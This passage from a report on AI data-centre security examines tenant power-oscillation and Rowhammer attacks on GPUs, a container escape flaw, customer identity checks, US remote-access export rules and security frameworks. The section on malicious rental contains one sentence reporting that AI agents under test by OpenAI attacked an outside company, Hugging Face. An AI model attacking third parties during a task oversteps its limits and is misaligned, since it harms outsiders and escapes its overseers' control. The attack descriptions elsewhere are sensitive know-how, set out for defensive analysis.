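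A power floor only helps against an attacker if the attacker can't turn it off. Either the software developer or the cloud provider can program the GB200's settings, so a provider worried about malicious tenants would have to control them itself. An operator that rents out bare space can't do this, because the tenant owns the servers. The team also built software called Firefly, which fills idle moments with extra calculations and slows the main job by less than 5%. Firefly works well against accidental power swings, but it needs close cooperation from the customer, so it is useless against a tenant who causes them deliberately.

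Batteries work whether or not the tenant cooperates. If the tenant spends equal time at 6 MW and 20 MW, its average draw is 13 MW, and storage must absorb or supply 7 MW to hold it there. The energy required depends on the length of each phase:

| Time at each level | Battery power | Energy per phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7 MW | about 2 kWh |
| 10 minutes | 7 MW | about 1.2 MWh |

The slow swing needs 600 times as much storage as the fast one. This is roughly why Choukse and colleagues recommend storage in each rack for the rapid swings, together with chip settings that limit how fast power rises or falls. They also suggest larger site batteries for future facilities. The grid can cope with gradual changes, but NVIDIA notes that generators may take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise. A limit of 1 MW per minute would spread the 14 MW change over 14 minutes.

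As a last resort, the operator can monitor the site's power draw for dangerous oscillations, slow the jobs responsible, and disconnect equipment if that fails. Disconnecting a whole site can unsettle the grid, and Simonovich and Beato note in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure* that a data centre can switch to its batteries within milliseconds. Slowing only the tenant responsible would therefore be better, but this requires meters and controls for each tenant.

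### Bit2Watt

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) makes the most alarming claims about malicious tenants and electricity. Earlier researchers had considered attackers who disturb the grid through networks of hijacked computers or household appliances. In *Bit2Watt*, the attacker is a legitimate customer who rents many GPUs and deliberately varies their workload, without needing special privileges or a break-in.

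The swings in this attack occur hundreds or thousands of times per second, much faster than those of ordinary training steps. The attack targets the inverter, the device that connects solar panels and batteries to the grid. A conventional power station has heavy spinning machinery that resists sudden changes, whereas an inverter relies on fast control software, which can amplify disturbances at certain frequencies. GPU power supplies add to the problem because they keep power constant. When the voltage drops, they draw more current, which can pull the voltage down further.

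The team tested parts of this chain on real equipment and simulated the rest.

| Test | Real or simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six GPU models, from the RTX 2080 to the A100 | Real | Power varied by 103–355 W per GPU at 1,200–6,000 cycles per second |
| A server room with about 100 GPUs | Real | Power stayed almost constant when the voltage changed by more than 10% |
| A solar inverter development kit | Real | The inverter was unusually sensitive at certain high frequencies |
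| An 8 kW test grid with six GPUs and about 40% solar-type supply | Real, with emulated solar panels and grid | The attack distorted the current and disturbed the backup power supply |
| A 1 MW local grid with up to 1,000 GPUs | Simulated | Severe distortion, and instability when inverters supplied most of the power |
| A standard 118-node test grid | Simulated | The grid split into two groups running at different frequencies |
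| A 9,241-node European transmission grid | Simulated | A cascade of failures cut off about 81% of demand |

The real experiments show that an ordinary program can make a GPU's power swing very quickly, and that six GPUs can disturb a small power system. The power supplies inside the servers absorbed most of the fastest swings before they reached the building's wiring. Part of the disturbance got through in a slower form because the backup supply had difficulty following the changes. The ripple in that supply's internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit but far short of a power cut.

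In the 1 MW simulation, the results depended heavily on the share of power that came through inverters. With a 90% share and 1,000 manipulated GPUs, total harmonic distortion reached 46.8%, which means that currents at unwanted frequencies were together almost half as strong as the main current. The guideline the team used allows 13%, and distortion was 19.6% even with a 10% share. Instability, in which oscillations grow instead of dying away, required a much higher share. When inverters supplied 80% of the power, it began at about 800 manipulated GPUs.

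These figures describe a worst case because the simulation assumes every GPU switches at exactly the same moment. Ji and colleagues calculate that, at 2,000 cycles per second, typical timing errors of a tenth of a millisecond would weaken the attack by about 20%. An attacker could compensate by renting more GPUs.

The model may have a further problem. The printed formula gives the GPUs' demand as 50 kW plus a wave of 200 kW in either direction, so it falls to minus 150 kW in every cycle. GPUs can't send power back to the grid. Unless the formula is a misprint, the simulation exaggerates the swing.

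The European result depends on still more conditions. The initial disturbance equals 2% of the grid's load, which on a 300 GW grid would be 6 GW, nearly six times the computing capacity of New Carlisle. Protective equipment must then disconnect lines and loads in a sequence that overloads what is left. In the simulation, this took 13 stages and disconnected 1,238 lines. The outcome also varied sharply with the number of GPUs and the timing of the attack, so an attacker would find the real effect hard to predict.

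The 81% figure is therefore not an estimate of what a malicious tenant could do to Europe. Disruption inside the tenant's own building is much more plausible. Distorted current heats cables and power equipment. The team calculates that doubling the current would trip a typical protective relay in about two seconds. Every tenant behind that relay, including the attacker, would lose power.

Money would not be much of an obstacle. Ji and colleagues cite rental prices of $0.39 to $2.99 per GPU-hour, so 1,000 GPUs would cost at most about $3,000 an hour, and the attack might need only minutes. Getting 1,000 GPUs behind the same electrical connection is harder, although schedulers often place a customer's GPUs close together so they can communicate quickly. Identity checks on new customers could also delay an attacker who wanted to stay anonymous.

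### A flaw in container software

Tenants who share a machine depend on whatever isolates them from one another. Many AI services rely on containers, which access the GPUs through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit.

*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of the host. The flaw, which Wiz reported to NVIDIA at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. A customer who exploited it could have read, stolen or altered the data and models of everyone else on the machine. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering and denial of service among the possible effects, so the flaw threatened integrity and availability as well as secrecy.

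The weakness was in software, so it didn't depend on a particular model of GPU. It affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, though some older versions were vulnerable only in one mode. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July 2025, and version 1.17.8 fixed the problem. Administrators who couldn't update at once could switch off the feature responsible.

Wiz demonstrated the flaw by making a container write a file on the company's own test host, so no other customer was harmed. Wiz sells cloud security products and had some interest in calling the flaw a "systemic risk" to AI, but its concern that such flaws will recur seems fair. It had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, and had shown that comparable weaknesses exposed sensitive customer data at two commercial services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. It advises data centres to assume that containers will fail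 and to put at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as separate virtual machines. Unlike an update that fixes a single flaw, a second barrier also limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Memory corruption on shared GPUs

A tenant may also be able to interfere with a neighbour through the hardware. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge. If a program reads certain rows of memory often enough, charge can leak from the rows beside them and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers had known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before anyone demonstrated it on a separate graphics card.

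In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), from the University of Toronto, produced eight bit flips in the parts of the memory they tested on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. They then tried four of the flips, one at a time, on five image-recognition models belonging to a simulated second user of the same GPU. Two of the flips severely reduced accuracy. In the best-performing model, a single flip cut it from about 80% to less than 0.1%. The other two made almost no difference because they changed less important digits of the models' weights.

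An owner would quickly notice a model that gets nearly every answer wrong, so this attack is closer to an outage than to silent sabotage. It also worked only if attacker and victim took turns on one GPU and had data in the same part of its memory, and if error correction was off. The researchers found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080.

Error correction, which stores extra data so that the hardware can repair a wrong bit, stopped the attack. It slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. NVIDIA's method of partitioning a GPU and confidential computing, which gives the whole GPU to one customer, also blocked the attack on a neighbour, because they keep different customers' data out of the same memory bank.

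A larger Toronto team soon overcame this defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips per gigabyte on the same model of card. Standard error correction can't repair two or three bits that flip close together, and the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour even with error correction switched on. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud GPUs found, the machine would be down for about 5.5 hours a day.

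The crashes can also use up the GPU's spare memory rows. The GPU replaces each damaged row with a spare, but each memory bank has only eight. Under NVIDIA's rules, the GPU counts as defective after the ninth such error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to reach. A malicious tenant could in principle leave the provider with a defective GPU as well as a temporary loss of service.

Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the host from an ordinary user account, with error correction on. The preparation took four days and the attack less than two minutes. The machine had a single user, so they did not show one tenant taking over another's work. A tenant who rents a whole machine already controls its operating system, so they would gain less from the attack than a tenant confined to part of a machine.

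Three of their four cards were in a commercial cloud, and the provider offered no way to turn on error correction. The team produced huge numbers of bit flips on all three, which suggests that at least one provider was renting out vulnerable hardware without the protection NVIDIA recommended. But the attack failed on every card they tested that had high-bandwidth memory, the type used in the A100 and H100, and on newer cards with the same kind of memory as the A6000. The evidence is therefore much more worrying for companies that rent out older workstation cards than for the largest training sites.

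No simple update appears to fix the vulnerable cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026 and that the researchers scheduled the release of their attack code for 15 November. OSG (2026), in an alert to research-computing centres, notes that the problem has no entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities, perhaps because Rowhammer affects memory chips in general. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program reads each row, but these are mostly improvements for future hardware. For now, a provider can avoid sharing vulnerable cards between customers and watch for sudden rises in memory errors. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can also confine a crash to the program that caused it, which protects other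 tenants from outages.

### Whether it has happened

No confirmed attack by a tenant on a commercial AI data centre or its other tenants seems to have become public. The closest cases are demonstrations by Wiz's researchers on real services at Replicate and DigitalOcean. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the official record of the 2025 toolkit flaw, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none" and the potential technical impact as "total". CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, three days after NVIDIA's bulletin, so it is weak evidence about whether the flaw was exploited later.

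The lack of cases may partly reflect a lack of motive. A tenant that trips the building's power also stops its own work and leaves behind an account and a payment record. Someone who has broken out of a container would often make more money by quietly stealing a neighbour's model than by damaging it.

But providers might also miss an attack, or mistake it for an ordinary fault. Ji and colleagues found that rack power meters typically take about one reading per second, which is far too slow to reveal a load that changes thousands of times a second. A simple detector that used such routine data performed poorly, especially when the attack was part of a real training job. Only dedicated electrical sensors improved it substantially. Memory attacks leave clearer traces, but the A6000's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. A technician who finds a card with many memory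 errors would most likely blame its age and replace it.

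## Renting compute to harm others, and checks on customers

A tenant that wants to harm people outside the data centre needs the facility to run well, so it has no reason to disrupt the building or other tenants. It rents ordinary capacity to run cyberattacks, such as a series of break-ins at banks, or to build a harmful model, such as one trained to write malicious software. It may also rent chips because export controls bar it from buying them.

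The timing of the harm affects what the provider can do about it. An attack hurts its victim during the rental, so the victim can complain and the provider can cut the attacker off. But a customer who trains a harmful model can take the finished file and run it somewhere else, so suspending them after training achieves very little.

Evading export controls is less clearly malicious. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, warns that foreign rivals could use rented chips to train and run models that help them develop weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. But a Chinese company that rents American chips to train a translation app may break the rules without wishing anyone harm. Evasion belongs in this section because it leaves the provider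 with the same difficulty. The machines behave normally, and whether the rental is a problem depends on who the customer is and what it intends to do.

Renting compute is malicious only if the customer intends to cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. This was not malicious rental, because OpenAI was a legitimate customer and did not mean to attack anyone. An identity check would only have confirmed that the customer was OpenAI.

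### Direct rental, middlemen and stolen accounts

The simplest route is for customers to rent in their own name. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish news article, cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented servers in Indonesia to gain access to about 2,300 NVIDIA chips it could not lawfully buy. The deal covered 32 of NVIDIA's GB200 systems and was worth up to $100 million. The chips were ordered only after the Indonesian operator had found its Chinese customer. Alibaba and ByteDance have faced similar claims about training their models in rented data centres in South-East Asia.

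If this account is right, the operator knew who its customer was, so an identity check would have uncovered nothing. Lawyers disagree about whether such deals were unlawful at the time. The INF Tech case is a well-documented example of direct rental, but for these reasons it is doubtful that the rental was malicious.

A customer with something to hide may prefer to rent through a middleman, either a front company that the customer secretly controls or a reseller, which is a genuine business that rents capacity and lets it out again. The closest public case seems to be Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major NVIDIA customer. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Megaspeed has faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. The allegations are unproven and concern the supply of chips, so it isn't clear that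 Megaspeed acted as a middleman for rented computing.

Honest resellers also make checking harder, because the provider contracts with the reseller, and the person using the machines may be two or three contracts away. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that existing contracts may not entitle providers to the information they now need about their customers' customers.

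When an attacker uses a stolen account, the provider's records accurately describe the account's owner, not the attacker. The former Cisco worker described earlier did something similar when he entered the company's systems at Amazon Web Services. Even a careful check by Amazon would have identified Cisco as the customer. The worker harmed Cisco itself, whereas a thief who wanted to attack outsiders would probably work quietly and leave the account's owner with the bill.

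| Route | Whose name the provider has | What might expose the real user |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rental | The real customer's | Screening, if the customer is already on a list |
| Front company | A company the customer controls | Tracing the company's owners |
| Reseller | An independent business's | Making the reseller identify its own customers |
| Stolen account | An innocent customer's | Login security and alerts about unusual use |

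### How a customer check works

Banks check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on how governments could halt dangerous AI development, proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing also make these know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Suppose a firm called Northlake asks to rent 2,000 GPUs for 90 days. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the contract is worth $10.8 million. The provider would first establish who Northlake is and who owns it, by asking for registration documents and the names of directors, then tracing the shareholdings up to the ultimate parent company. The ownership check matters more if Northlake is a front, because a front company's papers may be genuine.

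The provider would then compare all these names with government lists of sanctioned people and restricted companies. This is quick and fairly cheap, but it only catches people and companies that a government has already identified, so it would probably miss a company founded last month.

Most proposals include a compute threshold so that a student who rents one GPU for an afternoon doesn't have to go through these checks. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, call for a "dynamic" threshold that would capture high-risk frontier development and burden other developers as little as possible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes requiring providers to refuse any unverified customer who wants more compute than the threshold.

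A threshold can limit either the number of chips a customer uses at once or the total computation in a job. Counting chips is easier, but a customer can stay under the limit by using fewer chips for longer. A limit on total computation prevents this, provided the company applying it can tell which jobs belong together.

Once Northlake has its GPUs, the provider would watch for warning signs. Northlake may have said that it would run a chatbot, but then use all 2,000 GPUs for a single synchronised job that lasts weeks. Logins might come from a country where it has no staff, or an unknown company might start paying its bills. Under the November 2026 export rule, a data centre's refusal or inability to provide enough information is also a warning sign, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

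If Northlake couldn't explain itself, the provider would report it to the authorities. The law needs to specify how much a provider must know before this duty applies. A US proposal of January 2024 would have required a report whenever a provider had "knowledge" of certain AI training by foreign customers. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that knowledge included awareness that such training was highly probable, and that officials could infer this awareness from wilful blindness. A provider therefore couldn't have avoided the reporting duty by choosing not to ask customers about their training.

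The last step is suspension, which is technically easy but expensive if the provider is mistaken. Cutting off Northlake would idle $120,000 worth of computing a day, and if it really were running a chatbot, its users would lose the service. It may be better to reduce a doubtful customer's computing to below the threshold while the customer answers questions, but this would be much harder to defend if the provider had evidence of an attack in progress.

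Although the provider does most of this work, Egan and Heim also give the government a large role. It would set and revise the threshold with industry's help, and tell providers what records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. It would also need the staff and expertise to run and enforce the scheme, since providers' reports are no use if nobody in government can assess them. Finally, it would have to persuade other countries to adopt something similar.

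*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a broader role for compute providers, who would secure AI systems against theft and attack, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules. Both proposals concentrate on frontier AI, so they deal much better with a customer who wants to build a powerful harmful model than with one who runs a cyberattack from a few servers.

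### What billing and hardware data reveal

A provider can learn a good deal about Northlake without reading its code or data. The bill alone sets an upper limit on the amount of computation:

maximum computation = chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second per chip

An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision often used in training, so 2,000 of them could perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days. Real jobs fall well short of this peak. If Northlake's job ran at 40% of it, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴. Power readings and the chips' activity counters could help the provider estimate the actual percentage more accurately.

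The rental comes to 4.32 million GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of what Meta's 16,384 GPUs could supply during the 54 days of Llama 3 training described earlier. Northlake could therefore train a substantial model, though probably not one that matched the leading developers' latest models. The bill doesn't show whether Northlake trained one large model or fifty small ones.

Network traffic, like the power patterns described earlier, can help a provider tell training from serving. A large training job's traffic runs mostly between its own chips, whereas a service for users exchanges data with many outside addresses and is usually busier in the daytime. The provider can compare these patterns with the customer's stated use, and a mismatch is a good reason to ask questions.

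None of this reveals the model's purpose. A run that teaches a model to find software flaws so that engineers can fix them would look almost the same as one that teaches it to exploit them. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), an industry group's response to the US proposal, argues that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would cost little and keep providers out of their customers' work. A dishonest customer would lie on the form, but the lie might give the provider grounds to end the contract, and prosecutors might find it easier to prove than the model's purpose.

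The provider carries its tenants' internet traffic, so it can see signs of an attack, such as a rented machine contacting thousands of unfamiliar addresses, even if encryption hides the content. Victims can often identify the address that an attack came from, and the provider can match it to an account. Accurate identity records may then lead investigators to the person responsible, but if the account was stolen, they lead to its owner, who is also a victim.

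### The US rules on foreign customers

US officials have pursued two policies on cloud customers. One would make American providers identify their foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from hiding among them. The other extends export controls on chip sales to chip rentals.

The identity policy began with Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American providers of infrastructure as a service, or rented computing, verify the identity of foreign customers. The US Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal on 29 January 2024. The duty would apply to both new and existing foreign customer accounts. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the proposal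 also covered American providers' foreign resellers, which would have closed an obvious gap.

The proposal added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, as a later order from President Biden required. Commerce doesn't appear to have adopted any of it. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final rule seems to have followed. Almost six years after the original order, American cloud companies still seem to have no general duty to identify their foreign customers.

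A newer bill, the Cloud Security Act, would ask less of providers. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill, which two members of the House introduced on 26 June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This might help providers that already want to report suspicious customers, but it would do nothing about providers that prefer not to know about misuse.

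The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out a computer isn't exporting it, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The distinction mattered little until the US began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and that data centres there rented computing to Chinese companies that could no longer buy the hardware. A rule of October 2023 barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't expressly mention rental.

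In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that discouraged renting chips to Chinese customers but did not plainly ban it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), supplying advanced chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese firms became a "red flag" that the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained models with such uses for Chinese firms could be put on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. BIS also told exporters to update their internal checks, and Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warned that BIS might treat failure to do so as an aggravating factor in later enforcement.

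Congress considered a clearer solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled technology, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The office of Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that existing export law does not explicitly address remote access. The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate version went to the Banking Committee in December 2025.

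The Remote Access Security Act had still not become law by mid-November 2026. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Act was not among the three it named. If the Senate doesn't pass the Act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

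### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS issued an interim final rule without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will rent a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. These companies include foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

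"Significant" appears to mean more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Renting 750 H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs $45,000 a day. They would need more than three years to supply as many GPU-hours as Meta's cluster did in the 54 days of Llama 3 training. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be at least three times the limit, since GB200s are more powerful than H100s.

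The limit is therefore strict. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it "notably low" and notes that companies could export more than twice as much without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that BIS never enforced. NVIDIA's own policy was looser. Earlier in November, it reportedly told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under that policy, a site with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 to Chinese customers, about 65 times the new limit.

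National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers access through an intermediary as well as direct rental. BIS also expects chip suppliers to obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls the customers. An American-owned customer may also be a problem if it uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese firm. So a supplier may have to ask a data centre about its customers, and the data centre may have to ask those customers about their own customers.

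The duty continues after delivery, so if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, whoever has the chips at that point must obtain a licence, even if somebody else imported them. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get one. BIS will consider applications case by case. Systems used only to recommend products or content, like those of online shops, are exempt if the company files the necessary report.

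BIS may not have had the authority to do all this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not an export. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past deals as "contestable". A court may eventually have to decide, and companies that rented out chips in good faith have a strong interest in the outcome.

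Even if the rule survives, it covers only part of the problem. It applies to American chips abroad, so it doesn't seem to reach a Chinese company that rents capacity inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required that customer to be identified, but it is not in force. Neither measure is aimed at an American criminal who rents GPUs in Virginia, or at a hacker in a country that isn't under embargo. The rule also selects customers by where they are headquartered, which is reasonable for export control but a poor guide to whether a tenant is about to attack a hospital.

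### Privacy and trade secrets

Cloud customers often handle medical records, unreleased products or other secrets, and they may object to any scheme that requires their provider to monitor them. Most of the checks described here rely on identity documents, bills, power readings and traffic records, much of which the provider already has, so they don't require it to read a customer's work.

This reply is only partly convincing, because such records are sensitive too. If a rival learned that a developer had doubled its training capacity, it could guess that a new model was coming. The concern is practical, because Anthropic rents from a company that owns one of its competitors. A law could reduce the risk by limiting which employees see the records, how long the provider keeps them and what it must pass on to the government.

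The objection is stronger against the most ambitious proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that providers log all access and usage patterns under each user's identity, and that chips automatically report large-scale use to oversight bodies. A government could abuse such a system to monitor researchers or companies it disliked. Egan and Heim's scheme is easier to defend here because it limits the burden, as far as possible, to frontier developers.

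### The cost to small providers

The US Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, asked the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984. It argued that identity checks are costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It wanted the government to encourage good security practice instead, so that providers detect and limit abuse whoever the customer is.

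The complaint about cost is fair if the duty covers every foreign account, however small. Suppose a thorough ownership check costs $2,000. That is about 0.02% of Northlake's $10.8 million contract, but ten months' revenue from a customer who spends $200 a month. A threshold removes most of this problem. A small provider with few large customers would do few full checks, though it could still struggle with the fixed costs of trained staff, screening software and legal advice. Governments could help by supplying standard forms and a free screening service.

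Whether checks are ineffective depends on the kind of abuse. Someone who needs a server for an hour can use a stolen card and a false name, and may be gone before anyone looks closely. Renting 2,000 GPUs for three months means signing a contract, paying millions of dollars and dealing with the provider's staff, which gives the provider many more chances to notice a false identity. The Chamber was responding to a rule that covered accounts of every size, so it had good reason to think about small, short-term customers.

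### Splitting the work and moving abroad

A customer can try to stay below a threshold by dividing its work among data centres. Three unrelated data centres might each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, giving it 2,100 without any site exceeding the limit. The November rule adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. It is unclear whether running one job across three independent sites would link them, and the operators might not know about one another.

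Splitting a single training run between companies would also slow it down. Messages take much longer between buildings than within one, and connections between distant companies would generally be slower still, so the customer would pay for many GPUs that sat idle. This protection is weaker when the parts of a job need to communicate little, as when a customer runs many copies of a finished model. It may also weaken for training if engineers find ways to train with less communication.

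A central body that received reports from every provider could add up a customer's rentals. But it would need reports on rentals well below the main threshold, which would bring back some of the cost and loss of privacy the threshold was meant to avoid. It would also need reliable information about company ownership, since a determined customer would rent from each provider through a different company.

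Customers can also go to a country with no checks. The growth of data centres in South-East Asia after the US restricted sales to China is good evidence that customers do this, and that they can do it on a large scale within a few years. A purely domestic identity rule might therefore drive business away from American providers without stopping the customers it was meant to catch.

The US can influence foreign data centres because most of them want American chips. The November rule makes supply conditional on checks abroad and also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying recipients with American headquarters or parents. Some of these countries may also act themselves. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

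This influence will last only as long as buyers lack good alternatives. Telepolis.pl judges Chinese chips to be noticeably weaker than NVIDIA's, but they could still be good enough for many purposes. If they improve, or if strict rules give foreign operators a reason to buy them, the US will lose some of its control over who rents which chips. Egan and Heim included international agreement in their scheme to keep it effective in the long term, and the record of chip rental so far suggests they were right to do so.

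### Harm that needs little compute

A customer could harm people with a single eight-GPU server, which costs about $20 an hour at the price used above, or $480 a day. The server could run a capable downloadable model that writes fraudulent emails or looks for weaknesses in other people's systems. The customer would be at about 1% of the November rule's limit, and no threshold designed for frontier training would apply to them.

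Lowering the threshold to eight GPUs would cover huge numbers of students, researchers and small firms, and the attacker could stay below it by renting four. It seems more sensible to treat this as a limit of customer checks than as a reason to abandon them. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme won't address all AI risks. It aims to stop unknown customers from training very powerful models, which still takes a large and conspicuous amount of hardware.

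For small rentals, a provider can ask for a working payment method and basic identity details, then rely mainly on traffic patterns and complaints to detect misuse. It will often act only after an attack has begun, so it needs to respond quickly. Suspending an attacker within ten minutes of a credible complaint may prevent much of the damage, but a provider that doesn't read complaints at weekends could leave an attack running until Monday.

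## Protective measures and the scenarios they answer

How much protection an AI data centre needs depends on who might attack it. Measures that would stop a resentful intern may do little against a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit an employee and wait for years.

### Protection graded by attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the one before. The report considers 38 distinct types of attack, and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

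*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the top security level into detailed requirements. It describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion for a single operation. Few companies need to defend against such an attacker today. The known insider cases each involved one person with a grievance or a selfish motive, and much cheaper measures might have stopped them.

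RAND developed its security levels in response to the theft and misuse of model weights, so they are an unreliable guide to sabotage. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later extended the approach to research secrets, but it also focuses on disclosure. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that no equivalent framework exists for integrity.

Measures against the theft of model weights don't always prevent sabotage, and the two aims can conflict. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief can't copy them even if other defences fail. That limit doesn't stop an insider from corrupting the weights where they are. Extra backup copies help against sabotage but give a thief more places to steal from. A company that has reached a high level of security against theft should therefore check its defences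 against sabotage separately.

### The NIST draft

NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the accelerators, and the storage zone holds data and models. The access zone checks users and passes their requests inward. Administrators work in the management zone, which contains the scheduler, the monitoring tools and the link to the servers' management controllers. An insider could probably do the most damage from the management zone.

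Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. An AI data centre takes in more requests and data from outside, and it may divide accelerators among customers. They conclude that the access and management zones need closer monitoring than in a supercomputer. They also recommend:

- logging and guarding the gateway through which requests reach a model
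- checking every user, device and request afresh, even inside the network ("zero trust")
- using hardware that verifies its own software before running it
- requiring human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service
- recovering from faults without restarting the whole job
- designing in security and continuous checks from the start.

Most of this advice is sensible but general. The draft mentions malicious power and heat attacks by tenants but offers no specific remedy. It leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative, so it does little to address threats such as sabotage by a cooling technician.

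In a briefing carried by Mondaq, lawyers at the firm Wiley read the draft as dividing responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners, with the most emphasis on operators. Guo and Tomlinson don't distinguish the organisation that runs the building from the one that rents out the computing. They leave out the building, so most of the work they describe would fall to the compute provider.

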